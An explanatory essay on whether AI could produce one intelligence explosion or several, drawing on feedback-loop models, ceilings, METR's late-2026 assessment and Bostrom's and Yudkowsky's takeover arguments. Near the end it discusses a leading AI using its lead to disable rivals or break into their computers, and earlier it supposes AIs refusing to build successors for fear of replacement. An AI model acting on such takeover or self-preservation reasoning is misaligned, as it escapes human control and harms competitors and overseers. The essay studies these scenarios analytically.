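The essay explains cumulative selection with an example from the biologist Richard Dawkins. A monkey at a keyboard with 26 letters and a space bar would type the 28 characters of "METHINKS IT IS LIKE A WEASEL" about once in 10⁴⁰ attempts. Dawkins wrote a program that copied a random string with occasional errors, kept the copy closest to the phrase, and repeated the process. It produced the phrase in 43 generations, which took about eleven seconds.

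The Big Bang doesn't fit the essay's definition, because a speed-up needs a slower period before it. The other two events were enormous speed-ups. But the definition doesn't mention intelligence, so a singularity in DaSilva's sense doesn't have to be an intelligence explosion.

Three researchers on a Google team offer a list confined to intelligence. Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026), in *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*, argue that earlier explosions did not come from better individual brains. Each created a new social unit of thought, and AI continues the series:

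- **Primate groups:** primates' intelligence rose with the size of their groups, not with the difficulty of their habitat.
- **Language:** knowledge could build up over generations without anyone having to rediscover all of it. The psychologist Michael Tomasello calls this the cultural ratchet.
- **Writing, law and bureaucracy:** institutions could plan further ahead than any of their members. A Sumerian scribe who kept grain accounts did not understand what they did for the whole economy, so the system was in practice more intelligent than he was.
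- **AI:** language models learn from the accumulated record of human communication, and billions of people will work with an even larger number of AI agents.

Primates fit this account badly. The link with group size comes from the anthropologist Robin Dunbar, who proposed in his social brain hypothesis that primates in larger groups evolved larger brains to keep track of one another. That is an improvement in individual brains, even if social life caused it.

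Evans and colleagues also compare their series to the major evolutionary transitions, a list of eight changes that the biologists John Maynard Smith and Eörs Szathmáry drew up in 1995. The list includes the origins of chromosomes and multicellular life, and ends with the change from primate societies to human societies with language. *A reassessment of the “hard-steps” model for the evolution of intelligent life* (Mills, Macalady and colleagues, 2025) reports that critics have since objected to that last entry. In a major transition, things that could once reproduce alone come to reproduce only as parts of something larger, as bacteria did when they became part of the first complex cells. Language did not change human reproduction in this way. A more recent version of the list leaves language out and allows for colonial animals such as the Portuguese man o' war.

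The 1995 definition suits the argument of Evans and colleagues better. It describes the transitions as changes in how living things store and transmit information, and language, writing and computers all changed that. But chromosomes changed it too, and few people would call them an intelligence explosion.

### Many minds in one explosion

Evans and colleagues mainly argue against the picture of the singularity as a single giant mind. They expect intelligence to grow "like a city", as many people and AI agents cooperate and compete, and they think this has already begun inside individual AI systems. Their evidence is *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought* (Kim, Lai and colleagues, 2026), which two of them helped to write. The study examined reasoning models, which write out long chains of working before they answer.

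Two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, and four ordinary models were given 8,262 problems in mathematics, science, logic and other subjects. Another AI model then searched their written working for signs of conversation, such as a question followed by its answer or a clash between viewpoints. The share of attempts in which DeepSeek-R1 posed and answered its own questions was about 35 percentage points higher than for an ordinary model built on the same base. The difference between QwQ-32B and its ordinary counterpart was 46 points. Both figures are adjusted for reasoning models writing more.

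To test whether conversation improves the answers, the researchers gave a smaller version of DeepSeek-R1 arithmetic puzzles in which it had to combine a few numbers to reach a target. For example, it could make 32 from 25, 30, 3 and 4 with (30 − 25 + 3) × 4. The researchers identified a pattern of activity in the model that accompanies exclamations of surprise, such as "Oh!". Strengthening this pattern while the model worked raised its accuracy on 1,024 puzzles from 27.1 to 54.8 percent, while pushing it in the opposite direction lowered accuracy to 23.8 percent.

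They also trained a small model on these puzzles and rewarded it only for correct answers and a tidy format. As its accuracy improved, its output contained more self-questioning and internal disagreement. Training on written dialogues first sped up the learning. After 40 steps of training on the puzzles, a model trained first on dialogues solved about 38 percent of them, compared with 28 percent for one trained first on monologues. With a different base model, the figures after 150 steps were 40 and 18 percent.

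Evans and colleagues overstate the evidence when they say that conversation "causally accounts for" the advantage of reasoning models. The steering experiment used one small model and one type of puzzle. Strengthening a conversational pattern picked at random helped by only about 4 percentage points more than strengthening an unrelated pattern, so most of the benefit seems specific to the pattern for surprise. That benefit may come largely from stopping to check, since the steered model also verified its results far more often. Language models also learn from human writing, which is full of argument, so they may be imitating conversation rather than rediscovering it. Kim and colleagues take no side on whether a model's reasoning is a discussion among simulated people or one mind imagining a discussion.

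Even if every reasoning model did contain a society, the number of explosions would not change. Under the feeding rule, billions of agents that constantly exchange results belong to a single explosion, just as two laboratories that kept sharing improvements would.

The historical series has a similar problem, because its stages may not be separate explosions. Evans and colleagues call language models "the cultural ratchet made computationally active". If language led to writing and writing led to AI without a break, they were all part of one long process.

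DaSilva's essay describes one possible interruption, a million years in which stone tools hardly changed. That is about 40,000 human generations, which would count as a stall by almost any standard. In this account, the stall ended about 40,000 years ago with what the writer Jared Diamond called the Great Leap Forward, when paintings, carvings and musical instruments appeared. The leap was probably less sudden than that, because archaeologists have found engraved ochre and shell beads in Africa that are tens of thousands of years older. Still, nothing since then resembles the earlier stall. On this evidence, the series has only two periods of growth, one in the brains of our ancestors and one in their culture, with AI as the latest stage of the second.

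### A jump in ability or a loop

Neither period was an intelligence explosion in Good's sense unless intelligence improved the means of making more intelligence. Dawkins's program shows how much progress is possible without this feedback. Each generation builds on the one before and gets closer to the phrase, but the program doesn't get better at finding it, because the error rate and the rule for choosing the best copy stay the same. Natural selection mostly works like this too, although sex, which shuffles genes into new combinations, probably improved the process itself.

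The growth of our ancestors' brains may have involved another kind of feedback loop, in which clever rivals made social life more demanding and so increased the advantage of being cleverer still. But nobody used intelligence to design a better brain. Each gain required a chance mutation that then spread through a population, and brains took two to three million years to triple in size. Vinge's comparison doesn't show intelligence improving itself either. Solving problems thousands of times faster than natural selection is a huge jump in ability, but it doesn't imply that people could make themselves more intelligent.

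Culture is much harder to dismiss as an earlier intelligence explosion, because it improves its own means of learning. The cultural ratchet let people keep what earlier generations had discovered. They then invented writing, which stores more than anyone can remember, and later schools, printing and the experimental method. Each came from accumulated knowledge and made it easier to accumulate more. If the thinker is a whole society, as Evans and colleagues believe, a society that invents writing has used its intelligence to become more intelligent. Good accepted that a machine could improve itself by acquiring new equipment, and by the same reasoning a society could improve itself by building libraries.

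This reply is limited because a ratchet only stops knowledge from slipping back, and doesn't make it grow faster. A people that adds ten techniques in every generation will have a thousand more after a hundred generations, but the last ten will have taken as long as the first ten. If each generation instead adds 5 percent to what it inherited, the stock grows about 130-fold over the same period, but that growth is still only exponential. Whether cultural knowledge grew super-exponentially before modern times is much the same dispute as the one about ancient economic growth, and the data are just as poor.

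The other limit is that the loop has never improved the brain itself. A child born today has roughly the same brain as one born 40,000 years ago and spends about twenty years learning what adults already know. Developers can copy an improved AI system, with everything it has learned, in far less time.

Culture therefore contains a slow and partial version of Good's loop. If such a loop counts as an intelligence explosion, there was one before AI, and AI is continuing it because it never stopped. There have been none if the loop has to redesign the thinker. A historian could still number language, writing and computing separately, as is done with the industrial revolutions, but would then be counting technologies rather than intelligence explosions.

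### Biology's singularities

Biologists also speak of singularities, but they mean something quite different. The biochemist Christian de Duve published the book *Singularities* in 2005. In an interview recorded that year, Web of Stories' *Singularities*, he defined them as events or properties "that are single in the history of life". His examples include the common ancestor of all living things and the use of DNA to store genetic information. In *Homo*, a chapter of the book, de Duve (2005) names two singularities in human evolution, neither of which is a jump in intelligence: the split between our line and that of chimpanzees five to seven million years ago, and the descent of all modern people from a single group about 200,000 years ago.

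In this sense there have been many singularities, each of a different kind. To claim that there can be only one intelligence explosion is in effect to claim that it would be a singularity of de Duve's type, and his work helps show what could make that true. In *General Introduction*, de Duve (2005) distinguishes seven explanations for why something might exist only once, in order of decreasing probability. Wilbrecht (2006) goes through them in *Cosmic Chemistry and the Origin of Life*, a report on one of de Duve's talks. The last column of the table shows what each explanation would imply about other beginnings.

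| Explanation | Why there is only one case | Could there have been other beginnings? |
|---|---|---|
| Deterministic necessity | Physical and chemical conditions allowed only one outcome | Yes, with the same outcome |
| Selective bottleneck | Competition removed the alternatives | Yes |
| Restrictive bottleneck | Internal constraints, such as existing body plans, narrowed the options to one | Possibly |
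| Pseudo-bottleneck | The other lines gradually died out | Yes |
| Frozen accident | Chance settled on one of several equally likely options, and there was no way back | Only before the choice |
| Fantastic luck | The event was extremely improbable | Almost certainly not |
| Intelligent design | A designer chose it | De Duve rejected this as unscientific |

An event can have been likely even if it happened only once. De Duve summarized this as "Chance does not exclude inevitability". If a useful mutation has a one-in-a-million chance of occurring at each birth, it has about a 99 percent chance of occurring at least once in 4.6 million births.

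### How a repeatable event can look unique

The palaeontologist Geerat Vermeij doubted that many of these events were unique. In a 2006 paper, he reviewed 23 innovations that biologists considered unique and 55 that had evolved repeatedly. UC Davis' *Life, the Remake* lists the genetic code, sex, feathers and human language among the 23. Mills and colleagues report that he found the supposedly unique innovations were significantly more likely than the repeated ones to date from before 540 million years ago.

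He then looked at groups of animals that had independently evolved the same feature in more recent times, such as the shell tooth that some marine snails use to hunt. Between 50 and 75 percent of the groups with a fossil record contained five species or fewer. Such small groups can easily die out and leave no trace. If several groups evolved the same innovation a billion years ago, biologists today might know only of the one that flourished. Vermeij added that if two of the groups were closely related, later mutations could have erased the genetic differences that would reveal separate origins.

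An amoeba called *Paulinella* illustrates his point. The ancestors of algae and plants turned captured bacteria into permanent organs for photosynthesis, and *Paulinella* did something very similar with different bacteria about 100 million years ago. Biologists long thought this had happened only once in complex cells. Three photosynthetic species of *Paulinella* are known, compared with more than 500,000 species of land plants. If those three had lived and died out a billion years ago, we would almost certainly never have known about them.

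Another possible explanation for the age pattern is that evolution really did produce more novelties early on. UC Davis' *Evolution of New Physical Traits in Mollusks has Declined* describes a later study of 96 mollusc traits by Vermeij and a colleague. Of these traits, 46 appeared in the first 96 million years and the other 50 over the next 444 million, so the rate fell from about one every two million years to one every nine million. Some innovations may also have been as improbable as they look. *A smartphone analogy to explore the origin of animals* (2026) attributes the rarity of the most important ones to the number of factors that had to come together.

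Human language is too recent for Vermeij's explanation to apply in the same way. Any lost cases would have to be among our extinct relatives. Mills and colleagues think it possible that human-like intelligence evolved several times among them and that our species drove the others to extinction, though researchers disagree about whether we caused the Neanderthals' extinction. Even if Neanderthals could talk, they may have inherited the ability from an ancestor they shared with us, in which case it evolved only once.

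Mills and colleagues also suggest that if another species had built an industrial civilisation hundreds of millions of years ago, the evidence might by now have vanished or be hard to tell from natural traces. This is a reason to be cautious about saying that ours was the first, but it isn't evidence of an earlier one. The argument is weaker for an intelligence explosion than for an ordinary civilisation, because minds far more capable than ours would have had a better chance of surviving or of leaving something that lasted.

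An early winner can also prevent an event from happening again. Charles Darwin suggested in a letter that new life no longer arises from simple chemicals because existing organisms would eat those chemicals at once. *Priority effects inhibit the repeated evolution of phototrophy* (Burnetti, Stroud and Ratcliff, 2026) examines in detail the ability to live on light, which has evolved only twice, once with chlorophyll and once with a simpler pigment called retinal. In the paper's model, chlorophyll is more efficient in dim light and retinal in bright light. Retinal overtakes chlorophyll at roughly a tenth of full sunlight, close to the light level at which retinal becomes unusually common in the ocean.

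Together, the two systems cover every level of light. A third would start out crude and compete with rivals that evolution has refined for billions of years. The model can't show that a third system ever arose, but it explains why we wouldn't expect one to last. It also shows that there can be more than one early winner. Here there were two, because neither system could do both jobs well. The same reasoning could apply to a first AI project that blocked later ones.

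The first case of something can destroy the conditions that made it possible, which *The Cosmic Zoo* (2016) calls "pulling up the ladder". Life began in an atmosphere without oxygen. Some of its descendants then added oxygen to the air through photosynthesis, and life could probably not begin the same way today. But the oxygen also made other developments possible. Mills and colleagues estimate that people need at least 53 percent of the present oxygen level to live in a place permanently, and that open fires need about 88 percent, so without photosynthesis neither humans nor industry would exist. Humans may likewise have prevented any other species from evolving a rival intelligence, but they have also created the conditions for machines to develop one.

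## Whether one explosion can stall and another follow

An intelligence explosion could run out of one kind of improvement while other kinds remained. Better software, better chips and more chips all make AI more capable, and they take very different amounts of time to produce. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025) treat them as three feedback loops in *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*.

In the software loop, AI systems do the work of an AI company's research staff. They find better algorithms, produce better training data and get more out of existing models. This produces a more capable system on the same chips, and that system then does the next round of research.

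In the chip technology loop, AI does the research and design work of companies such as Nvidia (which designs chips), TSMC (which manufactures them) and ASML (which builds the machines TSMC uses). Better chips can run more AI researchers, or more capable ones, which then design the next chips.

In the chip production loop, robots mine the raw materials and build and run the chip factories. The extra chips help to train better AI, which designs better robots.

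| Loop | Time for one cycle | Chance that the loop alone would accelerate progress | Room for growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | About 3 months to train a new model, much less to adjust an existing one | About 50% | A trillionfold |
| Chip technology | Months to fit new technology into factories, and many more to make a large stock of chips | About 65% | A millionfold |
| Chip production | Years to build new factories | About 80% | A hundred-thousandfold with energy captured on Earth |

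The last column shows growth in effective compute, which is the amount of computation multiplied by the software's efficiency. Davidson and colleagues call these numbers very rough. For the software figure, they suppose that the first AI to match top human experts will need about 100,000 times as much computation for its training as a person's brain uses in learning. They then allow for software ten million times more efficient than the brain.

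The percentages depend on whether doubling a loop's input more than doubles its output. For software, the central estimate is that doubling the research yields 1.2 doublings of output. The next doubling of output then requires 1.78 times as much research as the last, but twice as much AI labour is available to do it, so it takes about 11 percent less time. However, the range is 0.4 to 3.6 doublings. At 0.4, each doubling would take almost three times as long as the one before, and the loop would soon fade out.

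In chip production, twice as many robots can build twice as many robots, so any improvement in the robots makes growth accelerate, unless raw materials become too hard to extract. The chance of acceleration rises to about 75 percent for software and chip technology together, and to about 90 percent for all three loops. These estimates leave out human obstacles such as regulation and war.

### How a ceiling ends an explosion

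Ord sketches how an explosion might run from start to finish if each cycle improved AI by a fixed percentage:

1. People do all the research, and capability grows exponentially at human speed.
2. AI does more and more of the research, so each cycle takes less time. The growth rate rises, which makes growth super-exponential.
3. The cycles become as short as they can get. Growth is exponential again, but at machine speed.
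4. Capability approaches a ceiling, and growth slows to a plateau.

Nobody knows how fast the third phase would be. Davidson and colleagues think effective compute could conceivably double every day or so, about 100 times as fast as in recent years. Their evidence that physical production can be that quick is that a population of fruit flies, brains included, can double within days.

The plateau could come at very different heights, because Ord lists several possible ceilings:

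- The first AI system might have flaws that stop its successors from getting far.
- The available training data might lack information about many skills, especially those that people cannot put into words.
- The best possible neural network might be far worse than some other kind of program on the same computer.
- The best possible silicon chip might be far below what physics allows.
- The solar system has only one star to supply energy.
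- Even a perfect reasoner would have to do experiments, could lose an unfair game and could not predict chaotic events far ahead.

A new method could raise any of the first four ceilings, and so could restart growth. The usual equation for growth with a ceiling shows how quickly this might happen:

growth rate = k(1 − A/K)

Here A is capability, K is its ceiling, and k is the growth rate when A is far below K. When A reaches 99 percent of K, the growth rate is only 1 percent of k. If a new method then raises K a thousandfold, the growth rate jumps to 99.9 percent of k. The second explosion would start at nearly full speed, because the AI researchers would already exist and would only have lacked things to improve.

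The restart would probably be slower than the equation suggests, because a new method often starts out worse than the mature one it eventually replaces. Chips are a plausible example of a stall and restart. Davidson and colleagues estimate that current chipmaking methods have room for about a hundredfold improvement, while the physical limit on conventional computing allows about a millionfold. An explosion driven by chip technology could therefore stall after a hundredfold gain, with a further ten-thousandfold available to anyone who found a different way to build chips.

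The last two ceilings are much harder to raise. A civilisation could spread to other stars, but Ord notes that its resources would then grow only with the cube of time, because it would fill a sphere that expands at a limited speed. Each doubling would take longer than the last, so this growth would not be an explosion. After 1,000 years of expansion, the next doubling would take 260 years, and after 10,000 years it would take 2,600.

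The number of explosions that could follow one another is therefore limited. Suppose an explosion must raise effective compute at least a thousandfold. With energy captured on Earth, the three loops together could raise effective compute by a factor of up to about 10²³, enough for seven such explosions. Capturing all the sun's energy would raise the factor to about 10³² and the number of explosions to ten. These are upper limits, and one very large explosion could use up all the room for growth.

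### When two rises look like one

Timing alone can determine whether a record of AI progress shows one explosion or two. Suppose that software and chips each follow an S-shaped curve that multiplies capability by 1,000, and that each curve takes a year to make 90 percent of its climb, measured on a logarithmic scale. The two gains multiply, so total capability ends up a million times higher. The table shows total capability as a multiple of its original level.

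| Time since software began to climb | Chips begin 4 months after software | Chips begin 5 years after software |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 74 | 32 |
| 1 year | 108,000 | 710 |
| 2 years | 990,000 | 1,000 |
| 5 years | 1,000,000 | 1,400 |
| 5½ years | 1,000,000 | 32,000 |
| 6 years | 1,000,000 | 710,000 |
| 7 years | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |

With a four-month gap between the two improvements, growth speeds up once and slows down once, and nobody could tell from the total that two curves had produced it. With a five-year gap, capability rises twice, with a long plateau in between. Capability ends at the same level in both cases.

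For curves of this shape, the growth rate has a single peak if the second curve begins within about five months of the first. If the second begins later than that, the growth rate has two peaks with a dip between them. With a gap of one year, the growth rate falls to a little under two-fifths of its peak before it recovers. Some people would call that dip a pause between two explosions, and others would call it a slow period within a single explosion.

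Real plateaus would also be less flat than the one in the table. Davidson and colleagues put the recent growth in computing power for AI at 4.2-fold a year. If software stopped improving but computing power kept growing at that pace, effective compute would still rise a thousandfold in less than five years. Progress after an explosion would then return to roughly its ordinary pace, which could make the start of the next explosion harder to spot.

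### Three explosions, three routes or three stages

Davidson and colleagues name three types of intelligence explosion. A software explosion needs only the software loop, an AI-technology explosion needs the software and chip technology loops, and a full-stack explosion needs all three loops. They think all three could happen in order, or only one or two, or none. The types overlap, since the earlier loops would probably keep running after later ones began.

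Three scenarios that they find fairly plausible lead to different counts:

- In the gradual scenario, software and chip technology are too weak to make progress accelerate. Growth takes off only when robots can build chip factories, so there is one explosion, with a slow start.
- In the bumpy scenario, a software explosion slows down after a gain of about a thousandfold. Explosions that depend on chips come later and start somewhat slowly. The record would look like the right-hand column of the table.
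- In the rapid scenario, software improves at least a millionfold within months. The resulting AI finds much faster ways to design and make chips, so the next explosion begins before anyone notices a slowdown. The record would show one rise.

The three loops are therefore alternative routes to an explosion if only one type ever occurs, and stages of a single explosion in the rapid scenario. Only the bumpy scenario gives a reason to speak of separate explosions. Even these count as one under the feeding rule if the stalled AI systems designed chips and factories during the pause. Later loops can also restart earlier ones, because new chips make possible new software that exploits them.

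Davidson and colleagues call their choice of three loops "natural but somewhat arbitrary" and show how to divide them further. For example, new chip designs, which engineers can start making within weeks, can be separated from new kinds of manufacturing machines, which take much longer to build and install. If each loop counts as one explosion, the number of explosions depends on how finely the loops are divided.

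The distinction still matters for who would be in control. Davidson and colleagues think a software explosion would most likely happen in the United States and give power to those who own the chips and algorithms. One that relied on better chips would give influence to countries such as Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands. One that relied on building factories quickly might favour China and the Gulf states. A second rise could therefore have different leaders from the first, even if its AI systems descended from the same models.

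### Nielsen's second singularity

Michael Nielsen, a quantum computing physicist, suggested a much faster sequence in a talk at the Singularity Summit in October 2009. According to a live report by The New Atlantis, he said a first wave of conventional AIs might learn to use quantum computers and create a second wave of even better, quantum AIs. This second singularity might come only a few hours after the first. People would already be unable to understand the new inventions, and the conventional AIs would not understand what the second singularity produced either.

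In Nielsen's sense of a limit on understanding, his scenario contains two singularities, one for people and one for the machines that overtook them. But it contains only one intelligence explosion if the first AIs go straight from improving themselves to designing quantum computers, because the gains never stop producing further gains.

The timing is hard to believe, because a few hours would hardly be enough to make the parts for a quantum computer, let alone build and test one. It is also unclear how much quantum computers would help. Nielsen told the audience that they had only a few known uses, such as factoring large numbers, which would break some codes. To cause a second explosion, they would have to speed up the calculations that make an AI more intelligent. He offered the idea as a possibility and, at least in the live report, gave no argument that they would.

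Utopia or Dystopia questions whether digital AIs would willingly build their own replacements. It imagines a "strike" by superintelligent minds that refuse to create anything superior to themselves, and suggests that the singularity might end this way. The AIs would then have chosen to plateau well below any of Ord's ceilings. But to stay there, they would also have to refuse to upgrade themselves. An AI that feared replacement could still add quantum hardware to itself, much as Good thought a reluctant machine could acquire new equipment.

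### Why there might be no explosion at all

Thorstad doubts that even the first explosion will happen. He argues that people who predict sustained, accelerating growth over many orders of magnitude are making an extraordinary claim and have not produced the very strong evidence it needs. He also gives several reasons to expect growth to slow down.

One reason an explosion might stall is that good ideas become harder to find. In the 1950s, a billion dollars of drug research, adjusted for inflation, led to more than 40 approved drugs in the United States. By the 2000s, it led to less than one. The productivity of research on computer chips fell 18-fold between 1971 and 2014, and companies kept chips improving at the same pace only by spending far more money and hiring far more people. Thorstad says the difficulty comes from the problems themselves, so AI researchers would face it too.

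The chip figures support the other side. An 18-fold increase in research is a little over four doublings. If chips doubled in power every two years, they did so about 21 times over the same period, or roughly five times for each doubling of research. Ideas did become harder to find, but progress would still have accelerated if better chips had brought a matching increase in the number of researchers. Davidson and colleagues also give a figure of about five chip doublings per doubling of research, but they expect a lower figure in future because AI would at first increase only the thinking that goes into chips, while machines and materials would lag behind.

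Thorstad's better reply to such estimates is that they describe only the period they come from. He makes this point against Chalmers, who argued that more intelligent designers build proportionately more intelligent systems and supported this by comparing Alan Turing with an average person. One case from the beginning of computing, when the easy discoveries were still available, is weak evidence about the thousandth round of self-improvement.

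Bottlenecks are another of Thorstad's reasons. If a tenth of the time a process takes cannot be shortened, the whole process can never run more than ten times as fast, however much the rest improves. *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Eth and Davidson, 2025) examines two possible bottlenecks in AI research: the computing power needed to discover better algorithms, and the time needed to train new systems.

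A bottleneck of this sort limits the speed of progress without stopping it. Ord points out that if AI made research ten times as fast, a decade of progress would happen every year. This would count as an explosion in the looser sense that Davidson and colleagues use, which requires only that the loop make progress very fast, but not if growth has to keep escalating. So people who agree on the size of the bottleneck could still disagree on whether there was one explosion or none.

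Thorstad also thinks intelligence grows much more slowly than the computing power behind it. In chess, Go, weather forecasting and protein folding, exponential increases in computing power have brought only linear gains. The best chips had about 33 million times as many transistors in 2022 as in 1972, but few people would say computers had become 33 million times as intelligent.

Whether game-playing programs have improved steadily or exponentially depends on the scale. As Ord explains, the Elo ratings used for chess and Go are logarithms of playing strength. Every 400 points multiply a player's odds of winning by ten, so a program whose rating rises steadily is exponentially improving its odds of beating a fixed opponent. Neither ratings nor odds are obviously the right measure of intelligence. This weakens both Thorstad's argument and any claim of exponential growth that relies on a convenient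 scale.

His remaining reason, that growth will meet physical limits, mostly concerns how large an explosion could get. Overheating, the cost of factories and the size of atoms may prevent chips from improving much further. These obstacles don't rule out an explosion in software, where the estimated limits are much further away.

The more recent *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) models a software explosion as acceleration that sustains itself while computing power and the number of human researchers stay fixed. The explosion happens in 49 percent of the simulations. It requires AI to become capable of more research tasks and also to do the tasks it has already taken over with less computing power, and neither kind of progress can make up for a lack of the other. Tadepalli finds that capability is probably improving fast enough, while efficiency is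 right on the borderline. Uncertainty about efficiency accounts for 45 percent of the uncertainty about the outcome.

The writer Ramez Naam is more sceptical. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026), he calculates that the loop would have to be roughly five to ten times stronger to sustain itself. He still expects AI to improve faster than almost any other technology, and he admits that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated it.

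If the software loop falls short, an explosion could still happen later. The estimates by Tadepalli and Naam concern AI improving itself, and a stronger loop might form once AI and robots could also design and build chips. Thorstad's objections would apply to that loop too, but its chances of causing an explosion don't depend on whether software alone was enough.

### What AI was doing for AI research in late 2026

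The most direct evidence about the loop comes from the evaluator METR, which spent 11 weeks between August and October 2026 studying whether AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR examined internal test results, computing power, staff numbers and surveys, and interviewed about 15 employees. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. It was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain this, and tentatively credited AI with about 80 percent of the current acceleration.

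The estimate is uncertain. The speed-up ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and it fell to 1.4 times when the analysis included other companies' models. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative, so outsiders cannot check much of the reasoning. It also says that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations.

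Some readers took the findings as a sign that an explosion was close. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, stressed that METR had seen no bottlenecks or strongly diminishing returns that would stop further acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculated that the real speed-up from AI was five months ahead of *AI 2027*, a scenario by the forecasting group AI Futures Project in which AI rapidly takes over AI research. They all now expect that in 2027 a company will probably be better off with AI researchers alone than with the best human researchers and no AI, unless someone deliberately slows progress.

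A doubled pace is strong evidence that AI already contributes to its own improvement, but it doesn't show that the loop can sustain itself. If the next two advances of the same size raise the pace to four and then eight times the original, progress is running away. If they raise it only to 2.5 and then 2.7 times, it is levelling off. The first doubling is consistent with either. Anthropic was also still adding computing power, so METR's finding doesn't show what would happen if that stopped, which is the condition in Tadepalli's definition.

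The kind of work matters too. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), a METR study published later in November, found that the abilities AI needs for AI research were improving fast but becoming harder to measure. In METR's original data, the length of task that the leading models could complete doubled every four months. The updated version adds much longer tasks, and Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that some abilities are still growing exponentially in it. Thorstad had asked for a plausible measure of ability that grows exponentially, and task length is a good candidate.

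But Newsroom America also reports weaknesses in judgement. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of them useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found acceleration mainly in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers. If choosing what to research remains a human job, it could become the tenth of the process that does not speed up.

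The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan expects something like this. He argues that AI can take over any task that people understand well enough to specify, but that people will still do the essential, hard-to-define work between tasks. He cites software engineering, where AI has come to write nearly all the code at many companies without making engineers obsolete, and where the benefits to users are still unclear. He also notes that Anthropic's own chart of how far AI has automated the company's work still showed zero at the highest level of automation. Past experience in programming is only a rough guide, though, and the work left to people might shrink as models improve.

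To tell a self-sustaining loop from a one-off gain, researchers would need to track the speed-up over several generations of models and separate the effects of AI, extra computing power and extra staff. Ord suggests that governments could require leading AI companies to report how long each cycle of improvement takes. If the cycles stopped getting shorter while capability was still rising, that would suggest an explosion had reached its third phase, before the plateau.

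## Whether several explosions can happen at once

In 2012 the writer Rick Searle asked on his blog, Utopia or Dystopia, whether different countries could have different singularities at about the same time. He guessed that each country would develop different technology because of its laws and culture. China was studying the genetics of intelligence, which many Europeans and Americans were unwilling to do because of the history of eugenics. The United States had many paralysed and wounded veterans, so it might make experiments with implants easier. Japan had a shrinking population and little immigration, so it might build robots. Searle thought that people within a single society could also diverge by income, with poorer people buying cheap genetic selection and richer people becoming cyborgs.

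He also saw that one path might block the others. In a country that made a breakthrough in AI, the technology would build on its own success, and genetics might never catch up. But a path blocked in one country could stay open in another, so each country could have its own singularity.

The length of a human generation is a bigger obstacle to Searle's idea. Children born with better genes would need about 25 years to grow up and start improving the method. In that time, an AI loop that took three months per round would complete 100 rounds. A genetic explosion and an AI explosion could overlap for long only if the AI one were very slow or had stalled. Implants would be quicker, because surgeons can operate on adults, but each new model would still need medical trials. If several explosions happen at once, they will most likely all be in AI, at rival companies or in rival countries.

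### How the first explosion might prevent the rest

The best-known argument for expecting only one AI explosion has three steps:

1. One project gets ahead, and its lead grows as the explosion proceeds.
2. The lead becomes a decisive strategic advantage, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's term for a lead large enough to let its holder dominate the world.
3. The leader uses that advantage to stop its rivals.

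In a 2014 book, Bostrom thought that whether several explosions could happen at once would depend largely on how long an explosion took. KatjaGrace (2014), in *Superintelligence 7*, summarised his argument for an online reading group. In past technology races, the runner-up was usually between a few months and a few years behind. The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb about four years after the United States, while the United States put an astronaut in space within a month of the Soviet Union. If an explosion took only days or weeks, it would probably be over before a second project could start its own, but if it took decades, several projects would probably go through it together.

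Explosions of intermediate length could happen one at a time or several at once. In Bostrom's example, two projects each need a year to get from human level to a strong superintelligence, and one has a six-month lead. Each project takes nine months to reach the "crossover", after which the AI contributes more to its own improvement than everyone else does, and three more months to finish. The leader finishes in month 12, but the follower would not reach the crossover until month 15, so the leader has three months to disable a rival that is still far weaker.

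The number of explosions in this example depends on where an explosion starts. If it starts at human level, there are two, which overlap for six months until the leader stops the second, but if it starts at the crossover, there is only one. So a decisive strategic advantage may limit how many explosions finish without limiting how many begin.

The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky expected an even more lopsided result. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), he described an extremely "local" explosion, in which a few leading projects keep their research secret and their AI systems are too different to exchange improvements. If the leader's abilities rose sharply near the end, a lead of seven days could be enough for its AI to shut down every competitor. He compared this with human evolution, in which our ancestors drew further ahead of chimpanzees because useful human mutations could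 not spread to chimpanzees. Knowledge does spread between countries. China's economy was growing at about 8 percent a year and Australia's at 3 percent, and Yudkowsky attributed the difference to China's ability to cheaply import what others had already discovered.

### Whether a lead grows

Suppose two projects follow exactly the same curve, one of them three months behind the other. If capability doubles every 3.6 months, about the pace that METR reported for task length in late 2026, the leader is always about 1.8 times as capable as the follower. Now suppose that capability follows the hyperbola 1/(t∗ − t) instead, where t is the time in months. The leader's t∗ is month 12 and the follower's is month 15, so

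leader's capability ÷ follower's capability = (15 − t)/(12 − t)

| Month | Leader's advantage, steady doubling | Leader's advantage, hyperbola |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.8 times | 1.25 times |
| 6 | 1.8 times | 1.5 times |
| 9 | 1.8 times | 2 times |
| 11 | 1.8 times | 4 times |
| 11.9 | 1.8 times | 31 times |

The follower stays three months behind. This delay becomes a widening gap only because the growth rate keeps rising, which is why Ord thinks self-improvement makes a winner-take-all outcome more likely. The first step of the argument therefore works if the growth rate keeps rising, but not if growth is steadily exponential.

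A ceiling on capability would make the gap temporary. If capability could rise only a hundredfold from the leader's starting level, the leader would reach the ceiling just before month 12, when it was 26 times as capable as the follower. The follower would reach it three months later. In 2008, a reader of Yudkowsky's blog post *Total Nano Domination* objected that, with an upper limit, a head start of 30 minutes means only that the leader arrives 30 minutes earlier. Another reader replied that a sufficiently intelligent machine could use those 30 minutes to break into its rivals' computers. Whether the first explosion prevents the second may depend on what the leader can do while it is ahead.

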